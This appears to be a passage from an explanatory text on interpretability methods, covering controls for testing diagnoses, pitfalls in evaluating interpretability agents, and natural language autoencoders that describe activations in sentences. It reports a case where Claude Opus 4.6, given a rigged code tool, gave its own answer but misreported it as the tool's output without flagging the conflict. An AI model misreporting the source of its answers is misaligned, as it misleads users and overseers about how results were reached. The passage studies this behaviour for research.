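A diagnosis is harder to test when several explanations can be true at once. Suppose that components A and B both copy the input, and the output is 1 if either of them is 1. Either component alone produces the answer, so a test that keeps one and removes the other would support "A does it" and "B does it" equally well. Setting each component separately to different values shows that there are two routes. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends using richer interventions of this kind and reporting every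 explanation that still fits.

Its other controls include shuffling a probe's training labels, randomly rotating the activations, randomising a single block of layers and testing partly trained versions of the model. It would also be useful to compare a lens reading with one from a model that has trained input vectors but random layers. If "Sydney" still ranked high after "Australia" in that model, the original reading might reflect only the similarity of the two words' input vectors. But an untrained network can't answer the question, so it is a better control for a reading than for the cause of an error.

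Explanations of trained models can also fail outside the prompts they were based on. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) re-examined an attention head in Pythia-160M that earlier researchers had described as attending to the previous token. In 150 samples of ordinary text, the head attended most strongly to the previous token only 42% of the time.

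They also had Claude Opus 4.1 explain the parts of six mechanisms that researchers had already described. Its explanations matched the published ones about as well when it was given a fixed set of results as when it designed its own experiments. It also seemed to have memorized at least one of the published findings. An AI system's agreement with a known diagnosis is therefore only weak evidence that the diagnosis is correct.

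### Descriptions in plain language

A natural language autoencoder describes an activation in sentences, which avoids the restriction to single tokens. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, built these tools at Anthropic from two copies of the model under study. One copy turns an activation h into a text z, and the other turns the text back into an activation ĥ. Training reduces the reconstruction error

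‖h − ĥ‖²

The trained versions recovered 60–80% of the variation in the activations. This formula does not require the text to be true or even readable. The researchers kept the text readable mainly by first training both copies on ordinary summaries.

Such descriptions can suggest a rival that nobody thought to look for. In one case, a user asked Claude Opus 4.6 to solve an arithmetic problem with a code tool that researchers had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct answer, 491. The model answered 491, but it misreported this as the tool's output and didn't mention the conflict. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out 491 before using the tool and then relied on that result. An attribution graph supported this, since a feature for "ends in 91" outweighed one for "ends in 92".

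The descriptions also contain made-up details. For a text about Korean historical records, one description named a source that the text never mentioned. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about the general theme were true more often than claims about details, and that claims recurring at several neighbouring tokens were more reliable than isolated ones. The rate of false claims stayed roughly constant during training. These checks cover only claims about the input text, because no one can directly check claims about what the model was "thinking".

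This risk is especially serious for associative errors, because the copy that writes the description starts with the same associations as the model under study and may draw inferences that go beyond the activation. Given an activation that contains only "Australia" and "capital", it might write "Sydney" by making the same error the researcher is trying to trace.

A researcher can test a description by editing it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "rabbit" to "mouse", along with related words, in the description of a half-finished rhyme. They turned both versions back into activations and added the difference to the model's activation. The model changed its rhyme about half the time, though some of the new lines were odd. They also changed "reward" to "penalty" in descriptions of a prompt that rewarded even numbers. The model gave more of the odd numbers that the user had asked for, and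 the edit worked better than a random change to the activation. The edit named no number, so this result is harder to explain by saying that the edit just made a particular word more likely.

The method uses a lot of compute because each description takes about 500 tokens to generate. Each autoencoder also works only on the layer it was trained on, so it can help identify a possible rival but can't show at which layer that rival became the leading candidate.
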